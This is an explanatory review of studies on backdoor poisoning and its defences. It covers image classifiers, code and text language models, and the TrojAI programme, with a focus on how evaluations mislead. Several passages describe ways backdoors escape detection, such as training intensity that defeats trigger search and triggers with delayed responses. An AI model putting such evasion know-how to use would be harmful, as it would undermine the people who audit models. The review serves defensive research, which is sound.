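The less well the network had learned the backdoor, the more poison the filter missed. The defence still worked in these tests, with a worst-case ASR of 2.0% after retraining, against 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Presumably the 57 poisoned images that the filter missed were too few for the network to learn such a weak trigger. A trigger that does not stand out but can be learned from a few dozen examples would be more dangerous, and these attacks did not include one. When Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random triggers, they reported on the attacks that had reached an ASR of about 90% before the defence.

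The filter tolerates some variety within a class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", it still found every poisoned image in that class.

The spectral signatures defence fails when the attack keeps the poisoned images close to the target class, as the hidden-trigger attack does by design. Saha and colleagues tested it on target classes with 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and told the defender which class to search. The filter flagged 135 images per class. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found about half of the poison. Training also cannot separate the poisoned images from the clean ones if the victim retrains only the last layer of a downloaded network, because the features never adapt to the poison.

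Even conventional triggers can make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, activation clustering and spectral signatures found most of the poison from BadNets and one other attack, but did poorly on four attacks with more complex triggers, most of which cover the whole image. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* adds that an attacker who knows the defender relies on this separation can design the poison to prevent it.

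### One filter, nine attacks

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best settings for one such filter, spectral signatures, change with the poisoning rate. The study tested the filter on CodeBERT, a language model for program code, which wrote summaries of Python functions and was backdoored to output a fixed false summary. There were three triggers: a fixed piece of dead code, dead code that varies at random, and changes adapted to each function. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% for every trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so any difference in ASR after the defence comes from the defence.

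The 28 defence settings tried against each attack varied the number of directions used for the score (1 to 50), the model that supplies the representations, and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). Earlier work on code models usually uses ten directions and removes a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, usual settings (%) | ASR, best settings (%) |
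|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3 | 28.1 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100 | 42.1 |
| Random | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 5% | 100 | 4.3 |
| Random | 10% | 100 | 99.0 |
| Adapted | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Adapted | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Adapted | 10% | 39.0 | 13.7 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine cases and that better ones lowered ASR by 41.67 points on average. In their table, ASR fell in only five cases, one of them by a single point, and the average is the sum of those five reductions divided by six. The "best" settings were also selected by their ASR, which a defender cannot measure without knowing the trigger, so the table shows how much the settings matter rather than what a defender could achieve.

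The number of directions mattered most at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, where the average ASR was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with fewer. This fits the variance calculation, in which a small amount of poison does not produce the direction of greatest variation, so the filter has to examine more directions. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions at higher rates, but the evidence for that is weak, because the averages differ by 6 points at a poisoning rate of 5% and 1.5 points at 10%, well within the stated margins of error.

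They also looked for a way to predict the attack success rate without retraining. Earlier work used recall, the share of the poison that the filter removes. Across all settings, recall correlated only weakly with success in stopping the attack (0.31), while the share of the remaining data that is clean correlated much better (0.76). Recall ignores the poisoning rate, and removing 90% of the poison leaves ten times as much at a rate of 10% as at 1%. Within a single poisoning rate, the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, because each can be calculated from the other once the number of removed examples is known. Yet at a rate of 5%, the reported correlations are −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share. Something else must differ between the two calculations, so the new measure needs an independent check.

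A follow-up test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, used 1% poison and 50 directions instead of ten. The ASR fell from 100% to 50% for the random trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted trigger, but stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. Filtering left practically the same share of clean data with both settings, so the improvement probably did not come from removing more poison. Every ASR is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that each was measured on very few test examples.

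### Triggers that a search can recover

Neural Cleanse examines a trained model. For each class, it searches for a small change that makes the model assign clean images from the other classes to that class. In a backdoored model, one class should need a much smaller change than the others, because the trigger is a shortcut into it. The method assumes that the trigger is small and that the search can find it.

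Neural Cleanse's search for triggers works well on strongly backdoored models. Li and colleagues used it to reconstruct triggers from four CIFAR-10 models trained with 10% poison, then made the models unlearn them. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3%, even for two triggers that cover the whole image, and clean accuracy fell by at most four points. But Neural Cleanse missed most of the MNIST models that Karra and colleagues trained with varied settings.

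Yan and colleagues varied the training on purpose, in 2024, and kept the detectors fixed. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model, on two classification tasks (film reviews and hate speech) with three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger t that minimises

average error of the model on (clean text + t), with the suspected target class as the label

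The third is a classifier trained on weight statistics from 100 other models, half of them backdoored. On 70 backdoored models from a standard benchmark, the three detectors identified 81%, 69% and 69% respectively.

Yan and colleagues compared default backdoor training, which stopped when the attack success rate reached 70%, with two variants. The gentler variant used less poison and smaller steps, and stopped at the same success rate. The more intensive variant used larger steps and many more epochs. Both variants made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

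Gentle and intensive training defeat a trigger search for different reasons. In a gently trained model, the error at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after default training, so even a search that reached the trigger would probably not recognise it. The difference in error does not show in the ASR. After intensive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the error is flat almost everywhere and the gradient does not lead to the trigger. The weight classifier failed on intensively trained models because their weights had moved much further than those of the models it was trained on.

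The count of 12 may understate the effect. PICCOLO caught almost none of the default backdoors in the film-review models, so its detection rate there could hardly fall. However, the comparison covers one fairly small model and counts only backdoored models, so it does not show whether false alarms on clean models changed. In this study the attacker trains the model and hands it over. A victim who trains on poisoned data could produce the same differences by accident, by choosing a different learning rate or number of epochs. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at several intensities in detectors' training sets.

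### Backdoors that fine-tuning or pruning can separate

Fine-tuning on clean images and pruning neurons depend on the backdoor occupying a part of the model that a defender can change without harming the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, fine-pruning relies on poisoned and clean images activating different neurons, and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) relies on backdoor neurons being unusually sensitive.

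*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning the whole network with retraining only its last layer, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. For dirty-label attacks at poisoning rates of 10% and above, both methods removed the backdoor, and retraining the last layer brought ASR below 5% while losing at most 2.5 points of accuracy. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both failed. The table shows the ASR in per cent at the lowest rates, with a new method from the same paper in the last column.

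| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Last layer only | Whole network | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 0.2 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 0.1 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 0.6 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Clean-label | 1% | 99.2 | 100 | 94.8 | 0.3 |
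| Clean-label | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |

BadNets had an ASR of 100% at all these rates, so ASR without a defence does not show any difference between the backdoors. Min and colleagues plotted the internal representations for the Blended attack and found that triggered images formed their own group at 10% poison but lay among the target-class images at 1%. At the lower rate, a new last layer that classifies the target class correctly will therefore also put the triggered images in that class.

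If this explanation is right, forcing the representations to move should help. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and fine-tuned everything else. Over the eight settings in the table, the average ASR was 15%, compared with 91% when they retrained only the last layer, and clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Their final method starts with a random last layer w and minimises

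error on clean images + α × (w · original w)

with the length of w held fixed. The second term pushes the new last layer away from the old one, and the representations have to follow.

Wu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a lightly poisoned model is harder to clean partly because it already fits the clean images better. Before the defence, their backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Images that a model already fits produce almost no gradient, so fine-tuning on them hardly changes its weights.

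Pruning can also fail abruptly. In experiments by Min and colleagues, ANP left the clean-label attack with an ASR of 4.8% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 4.2% at 1%, but 98.2% at 0.5%. ANP's average ASR over all 19 CIFAR-10 settings was 7.9%, and would have been 2.9% without the 98.2% result. The trace that ANP uses also depends on the architecture. The published code works only on batch-normalisation layers, so Min and colleagues could not run it on a transformer that has none.

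Feature shift tuning had an average ASR of 0.5% on the same 19 settings and lost one point of clean accuracy. The paper gives I-BAU an average ASR of 54% on CIFAR-10, but the 19 individual results average 21%, which cuts feature shift tuning's claimed lead from 32 points to about 16. The setting α was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, so someone with a new dataset still has to choose it without seeing the ASR. Min and colleagues also describe a successful test against an adaptive attacker, but that attack was designed to defeat filters that need separate representations, and feature shift tuning does not need them to be separate beforehand.

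### When a weak attack makes a defence look good

In the table above, SSBA reached an ASR of only 50% without any defence at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, so the 12.7% left after fine-tuning the whole network is less of a success than it looks next to the 99.1% for BadNets. The problem is clearer with WaNet, which had an undefended ASR of 16.6% at the same poisoning rate. All seven defences that Min and colleagues compared brought it to 1.3% or less, but this is little evidence of which defence is better, or of whether any would stop WaNet once the model had learned it properly.

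A weak attack makes a defence look better if a paper reports only the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence, but it lowers the defence effectiveness rate. Two papers with the same data could therefore rank the same defences differently if they use different measures.

Leaving out failed attacks avoids part of the problem. Min and colleagues dropped the clean-label attack on German traffic signs, where its ASR was below 10%, and several attacks on Tiny ImageNet with an ASR below 20%. But a cut-off does not remove attacks that partly work, and near the resistance point a lower ASR after a defence may only reflect a different random seed. A benchmark of only strong attacks at high poisoning rates, however, favours defences that need a strong trace. ABL, spectral signatures and plain fine-tuning all did better in some tests against backdoors that the model had learned well.

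### When a defence changes the training recipe

A defence that retrains the model also sets a learning rate, a number of epochs and often an augmentation scheme. Each of these settings can weaken a backdoor even without the defence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised the resistance point three- to fivefold on most of their datasets by changing only such settings.

The evaluation of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) contains this confound. Li and colleagues trained the undefended models without augmentation, because it hinders the attacks, but used random crops, flips and cutout for all the defences. ABL used them during its 60 middle epochs. The difference in training shows in clean accuracy, which after the clean-label attack was 83.4% without a defence and 89.0% with ABL. A defence that only removed a backdoor would not be expected to add five points.

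The effect of augmentation on ASR probably varies by attack. ABL reduced the clean-label attack's ASR from 99.8% to 0%, but crops and flips (with normalisation) had nearly stopped the same kind of attack in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, so augmentation could account for some or all of ABL's success against it. This may also explain a conflict with BackdoorBench, where ABL failed to isolate a single poisoned image from the clean-label attack at a poisoning rate of 5%. Li and colleagues report an ASR of 0% after ABL even at 1%, which shows that the backdoor was gone but not that ABL had isolated the poisoned images. The networks also differed, so augmentation is only one possible explanation. BadNets often survives augmentation, so the unlearning stage probably explains more of ABL's success against it.

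The missing control is a model trained with the defence's recipe but without its defensive step. Tran and colleagues come closer to this by retraining the same network on the filtered data, but retraining uses a new random seed and slightly less data. These differences hardly matter for a backdoor with a 99% attack success rate, but could matter for one at 74%.

### Do guarantees avoid the problem?

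*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes defences that can certify that no attack within the attacker's budget will succeed. These defences assume a limit on that budget, such as the number of poisoned examples, instead of assuming that a backdoor leaves a particular trace.

A simple scheme shows how this can work. The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, using a rule that looks only at the example itself, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. An attacker who adds m poisoned examples reaches at most m models. Each changed vote can take one vote from the leading class and give it to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. The result for a given input therefore cannot change if

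lead of the winning class > 2m

The guarantee holds for any trigger, architecture or learning rate, even if a single poisoned example completely controls the model trained on it. But its usefulness still depends on the training configuration, which affects how accurate the separate models are and how often they agree.

The number of models needed rises quickly with m. After Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tuned their CIFAR-10 model, the test task needed 16 poisoned images, and protecting against that many requires a lead of at least 33 votes. A hundred models could provide that lead if 67 of them agree, but each would see only 500 images. To protect against 500 poisoned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the defender needs at least 1,001 models that all agree. Each would be trained on about 50 images, or five per class, and would be a poor classifier. To protect against the 250 poisoned documents in the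 pretraining experiment of Souly and colleagues, a developer would have to pretrain at least 501 language models.

The guarantee also has conditions that a training pipeline can break unnoticed. If all k models start from the same downloaded weights, a backdoor in those weights reaches every one of them. If the defender tunes the hyperparameters on the whole dataset, a poisoned example can influence all the models through that choice. The proof also establishes only that an input with a trigger gets the label the models would have given it without poisoned data, which may still be wrong.

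Other guarantees, such as the theorem of Manoj and Blum on adversarial training, limit the possible triggers instead of the poison count.

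## How should attacks and defences be compared so that the result carries over?

Most defences come with no guarantee, so a user has to judge from experiments whether one will protect a new model. Those experiments usually cover a few poisoning rates and one or two kinds of network, and the results often change outside that range. Seven steps would make them more likely to hold:

1. Fix the threat model, meaning who supplies the data, who chooses the training settings, what limits the attacker works under and what the defender can see. The paper that introduced convex polytope compared it, under a fixed pixel limit, with a version of feature collision that had only a penalty on large changes. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, the two attacks had never met on equal terms.
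2. Sample training configurations that a real victim would use. Victims tune for clean accuracy, so a recipe with poor accuracy does not belong in the sample, however well the attack does on it.
3. Report ASR as a curve over the poison count, and state the size of the training set. A single rate can fall on the flat part of one attack's curve and the steep part of another's.
4. Give the undefended baseline for every cell, that is, for every combination of attack, poison count and configuration. For a defence that retrains the model, add a baseline trained with the defence's recipe but without its defensive step.
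5. Tune the attack, the defence and the baseline with equal effort. Ordinary tuning can make a model several times harder to backdoor, so a tuned defence may beat an untuned baseline because of the tuning alone.
6. Test the defence on unpoisoned data, since many of its users will have no backdoor to remove, and against an adaptive attacker, since attackers can read the paper too.
7. Hold out some configurations until the final test. Anyone who keeps adjusting a defence while looking at the same configurations will fit it to them.

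Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend several of these steps in their 2025 *SoK*, along with reporting running times and repeating runs.

### Which poison counts to test

The counts of poisoned images have to span the attack's threshold. In the 2025 re-test, BadNets against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was already far above its threshold at the lowest poisoning rate, so its undefended curve was nearly flat over the whole range. The resistance points that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured on CIFAR-10 ran from 3 to 128 images. Counts of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 would cover that range and locate each threshold to within a factor of about three.

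A curve also shows how many more poisoned images an attacker needs when a defence is used. If an undefended model learns the trigger from 50 images and a defended one needs 500, the defence has raised the number required tenfold, whichever poisoning rate other papers use. The curves of two defences can cross, in which case a test at one rate would show only one of the two rankings.

### Scoring against the undefended baseline

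TrojAI was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. From 2020 it ran contests in detecting backdoors, and later in removing them. For the removal contests, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, define a score called fidelity:

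fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

The table compares it with the defence effectiveness rate (DER) for four outcomes.

| Outcome | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The defence changes nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| ASR falls from 100%, but a CIFAR-10 model is left guessing | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| ASR falls from 100%, but a Tiny ImageNet model is left guessing | 0.71 | 0.01 |
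| ASR falls from 20% to 0% with no loss of accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Fidelity gives a score near zero to models whose accuracy has collapsed, and it does not penalise a defence for facing a weak attack. But it magnifies small changes when the undefended ASR is low. A fall in ASR from 2% to 1% scores 0.5, although both figures could be ordinary misclassification. A score of 0.5 could also mean that the defence halved the ASR without reducing accuracy, or removed the backdoor but halved the accuracy. Evaluators should therefore report ASR and clean accuracy beside the score, and leave out results where the undefended ASR is barely above that of a clean model.

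### How many runs a comparison needs

The ASR of one trained model is easy to measure precisely. With 9,000 test images and an ASR of 50%, the sampling error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 9,000) ≈ 0.5 points

The variation between training runs is usually much larger, and testing on more images does not reduce it. Suppose ASR after a defence has a standard deviation of 20 points from run to run. With ten runs of each of two defences, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 20 × √(2/10), or 8.9 points. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, it must be at least 2.1 times this, or about 19 points.

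| Runs of each defence | Smallest gap that stands out (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 29 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 40 | 9 |

Even these gaps are too small to plan an experiment around. If the true difference is exactly 19 points, about half of all ten-run comparisons will miss it. The true difference has to be about 27 points for ten-run comparisons to detect it four times out of five.

Running both defences on the same poisoned models makes the comparison more precise, because the variation they share cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.8 across models, ten pairs can detect a gap of 9 points, compared with 19 without pairing. Pairing helps little when the variation comes from the defences themselves, as it probably did in the ten-run experiment of the 2025 re-test.

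The calculation also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, but backdoors often work completely or not at all. If a defence removes a backdoor entirely in 23 runs out of 24 and leaves an ASR of 100% in the other, the standard deviation of the ASR is 20 percentage points. An evaluator who runs this defence ten times has a 65% chance of seeing no failure. Even after ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

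Abad, Krček and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The last two work badly for all-or-nothing results. For the defence that fails once in 24 runs, the interquartile range is zero. The coefficient of variation is 4.8, and it would rise to about 10 if the defence improved to one failure in 100. It is more informative to report the share of runs in which the backdoor survived, along with the result of every run.

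### What a full grid costs

Testing 15 defences against five attacks at five poisoning rates, on four architectures and three datasets, takes

15 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 4,500 runs

The completed runs of the 2025 re-test averaged roughly 1.5 hours each. At that speed, the 4,500 runs would take 281 days of computing, and running each with ten seeds would take 7.7 years. Testing every combination of three learning rates, two optimisers and augmentation on or off would multiply this by 12, to 92 years.

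The actual computing time would be higher, because the 1.5 hours exclude runs that failed or timed out. Abad, Krček and colleagues estimate that their reported experiments used about 78% of their available computing credits. With preparation and repeats, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

They propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would reuse. Undefended baselines are a good place to start, since every defence paper needs them and the grid above has only 300 undefended cells. The list would also need maintenance. The TrojAI organisers wanted to run older detectors on newer models, but the detectors could not load those models after an upgrade to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

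### Running part of the grid

A fractional design is a subset of the full grid that keeps the settings balanced. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how augmentation, the optimiser and the batch size affect an attack. With two values of each, the full grid has eight runs, but four can be enough:

| Run | Augmentation | Optimiser | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | SGD | 1,024 |
| 2 | On | SGD | 128 |
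| 3 | Off | Adam | 128 |
| 4 | On | Adam | 1,024 |

To estimate the effect of augmentation, the evaluator subtracts the average ASR of runs 1 and 3 from that of runs 2 and 4. Each pair includes both optimisers and both batch sizes, so those settings balance out. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did, would also take four runs here, but each effect would be estimated from two runs instead of four. This would double the variance of the estimate, and the estimate would hold only for that baseline.

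Fractional designs can mislead when settings interact. Suppose the attack always succeeds except when the victim combines augmentation with SGD. Only run 2 then fails, so the average ASR is 50% for batches of 128 and 100% for batches of 1,024. Batch size appears to have a large effect, although it has none. Such interactions are probably common, as they were among the hyperparameters that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov analysed. An evaluator who suspects that two settings interact should run every combination of those two.

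The evaluator could cut the grid from 4,500 runs to 1,500 by testing each attack and poisoning rate on all four architectures but on only one dataset per architecture, rotating the datasets. This keeps the whole ASR curve for each attack, though each point averages over fewer datasets.

Random sampling goes further. For each run, the evaluator draws an architecture, a dataset, a learning rate and the other settings at random from a list of realistic recipes. With c configurations and s seeds for each, the standard error of a defence's average ASR is

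√(V/c + W/(c × s))

where V is the variance between configurations and W the variance between seeds. Take standard deviations of 30 points between configurations and 20 between seeds. A hundred runs give a standard error of 9.7 points if the evaluator spends them on ten configurations with ten seeds each, and 3.6 points on 100 configurations with one seed each. For a fixed number of runs, new configurations always beat repeated seeds, although a few repeats are still necessary to measure the seed variance.

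At 100 runs per defence, 15 defences take 1,500 runs, or about 94 days. Testing every defence on the same 100 sampled configurations makes the comparisons paired. The sample also has a 95% chance of including at least one configuration of any given type that makes up 3% of the population. An average can hide a rare type of configuration on which the defence always fails, so the evaluator should publish the worst results along with the mean.

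Randomly sampling training recipes supports conclusions about the list they were drawn from, so the choice of list matters. Published recipes and the default settings of popular libraries are a reasonable start, once those with poor clean accuracy are removed. If every recipe on the list trains a ResNet, the results may not carry over to other architectures, however many recipes are sampled.

### Default or tuned settings?

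Running every defence with its published settings, as in the 2025 re-test, takes the least work and gives the evaluator no opportunity to favour one method. Many users would also run the defences with those settings.

The argument against using default settings is that they are not neutral. Each defence's developers chose them by experiment, mostly on small datasets and ResNets, and Abad, Krček and colleagues found that most papers give no clear strategy for choosing settings in an unfamiliar situation. The guidelines in *SoK* are more flexible than its experiments, and allow either default settings or the same tuning effort for every defence.

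A comparison that tunes every defence with the same effort has to define effort. Twenty trials may be plenty for a defence with one setting to tune and far too few for a defence with five. Equal computing time is probably a better measure than an equal number of trials, because it reflects the resources a user needs, though it favours fast defences.

The information that tuning is allowed to use matters even more. If the evaluator picks the settings with the lowest ASR, as Le and colleagues did for their best case, the result is an upper bound on the defence's performance that no real defender could reach. If the evaluator uses only clean accuracy, the search will favour settings that leave the backdoor intact. As a compromise, the defender can plant their own backdoor, much like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test task, and tune the defence to remove it. The defender knows this trigger, so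 they can measure its ASR. The gain from tuning would probably be smaller for other attacks, as it was when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tuned ordinary hyperparameters.

A comparison could report a defence's results with default settings, after tuning with information a defender would have, and with the best possible settings. A large difference between the first two would show that tuning is worthwhile. Twenty trials for each of 15 defences on all 12 pairs of architecture and dataset would add 3,600 runs, or 225 days. Tuning on a few development configurations and then freezing the settings takes far fewer runs and shows whether the settings transfer.

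The same rule applies to the attacker, within the limits of the threat model. An attacker who only supplies data can tune the trigger and the choice of poisoned examples on their own models, but should then be tested on victim models whose settings they did not choose.

### How TrojAI varied its test models

The TrojAI programme came closer than most academic papers to sampling configurations. Its organisers built 27 sets containing 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the threat model, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer, so detectors had access to the model but not the poisoned data.

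In each round, the organisers varied things such as the architecture, the number of classes, the training settings and the trigger. Triggers for image classifiers included coloured polygons and colour filters over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour.

The threat model affected which detectors did well. Reese and colleagues write that methods that examine a model's weights suit models fine-tuned from a public original, because the defender can study how the weights changed. Methods that search for the trigger did better on models trained from scratch. The organisers trained models from scratch whenever they had the resources, but not for the language-model rounds.

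Most rounds had a public training set of models, a hidden test set and a hidden holdout set. Teams submitted programs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on its own machines without internet access. Teams could submit about twice a day and see their scores, so they could slowly fit a detector to the test set without seeing it. The holdout set was meant to reveal this overfitting.

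In the image-classification round of February 2021, several detectors did much better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The holdout set came from the same round and covered the same range of configurations. When Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, many failed outside their own round. One team's later detectors did well on their own round and some did reasonably well on the earlier two, which suggests that exposure to more configurations helped. Testing on held-out models from the same round therefore missed failures that appeared when detectors were tested on other rounds.

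The scoring rule also changed what teams worked on. Detectors output the probability that a model has a backdoor, and the early rounds used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. One team output only 0 and 0.92 and got the best cross-entropy of its round, 0.147. Another of its submissions separated backdoored from clean models better but got a worse score, 0.244. The organisers later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model above a random clean one.

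The AUC does not depend on the proportion of models that have backdoors, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. When half of the models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, 90% of the alarms are correct. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme, often because a detector had flagged ordinary misclassification errors.

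### What made TrojAI's backdoors hard to detect

To find out which training settings matter, the organisers fitted a decision tree to each good detector's results and measured how much each setting changed the detector's accuracy. The settings that mattered were quite different in two image rounds.

| Property of the model | Harder to judge, February 2021 | Harder to judge, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
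| Accuracy on the task | Lower | Higher |
| Simulated fog and rain in the images | Less likely | More likely |
| Number of classes | Fewer for one team, more for the other | Fewer than 15 |
| Architecture | Almost no effect | Large effect for some teams |

One team's detectors in the 2022 round correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models but only 67% of the MobileNetV2 models. The effect of the learning rate also varied between rounds. Higher rates made models slightly harder to classify in that round, but in an object-detection round a month earlier, the detectors correctly classified 85% of the models trained with higher rates and 68% of those trained with the lowest.

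Some of these reversals may be real, because the rounds involved different teams and newer architectures. But in the 2021 round the organisers had not controlled the weather effects, and low probabilities were much more common than high ones. Reese and colleagues put more weight on the 2022 round because its design was better balanced. The 2021 analysis also covered only about 300 of the roughly 900 million combinations that the selected settings allowed. Training even a simple image model took 5 to 10 hours on one graphics processor.

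The way the organisers planted a backdoor could matter more than any of these settings. In one round of language models, they trained some backdoors to produce the target response directly after the trigger and others to produce it at a random later point. Linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal representations) detected the first type with an average AUC of 0.998 and the second with 0.865. A benchmark containing only the first type would have made the probes look almost perfect.

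TrojAI also admitted only backdoors that worked well, which is sensible for a contest but limits what the scores mean. In a question-answering round, poisoned models needed a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues later ran the detectors on rejected models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. The language-model round required an ASR above 95%, and four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results of these four detectors varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. The original test set also had only 12 models, so neither result is precise, but a perfect score on strong backdoors clearly did not guarantee good detection of weaker ones.
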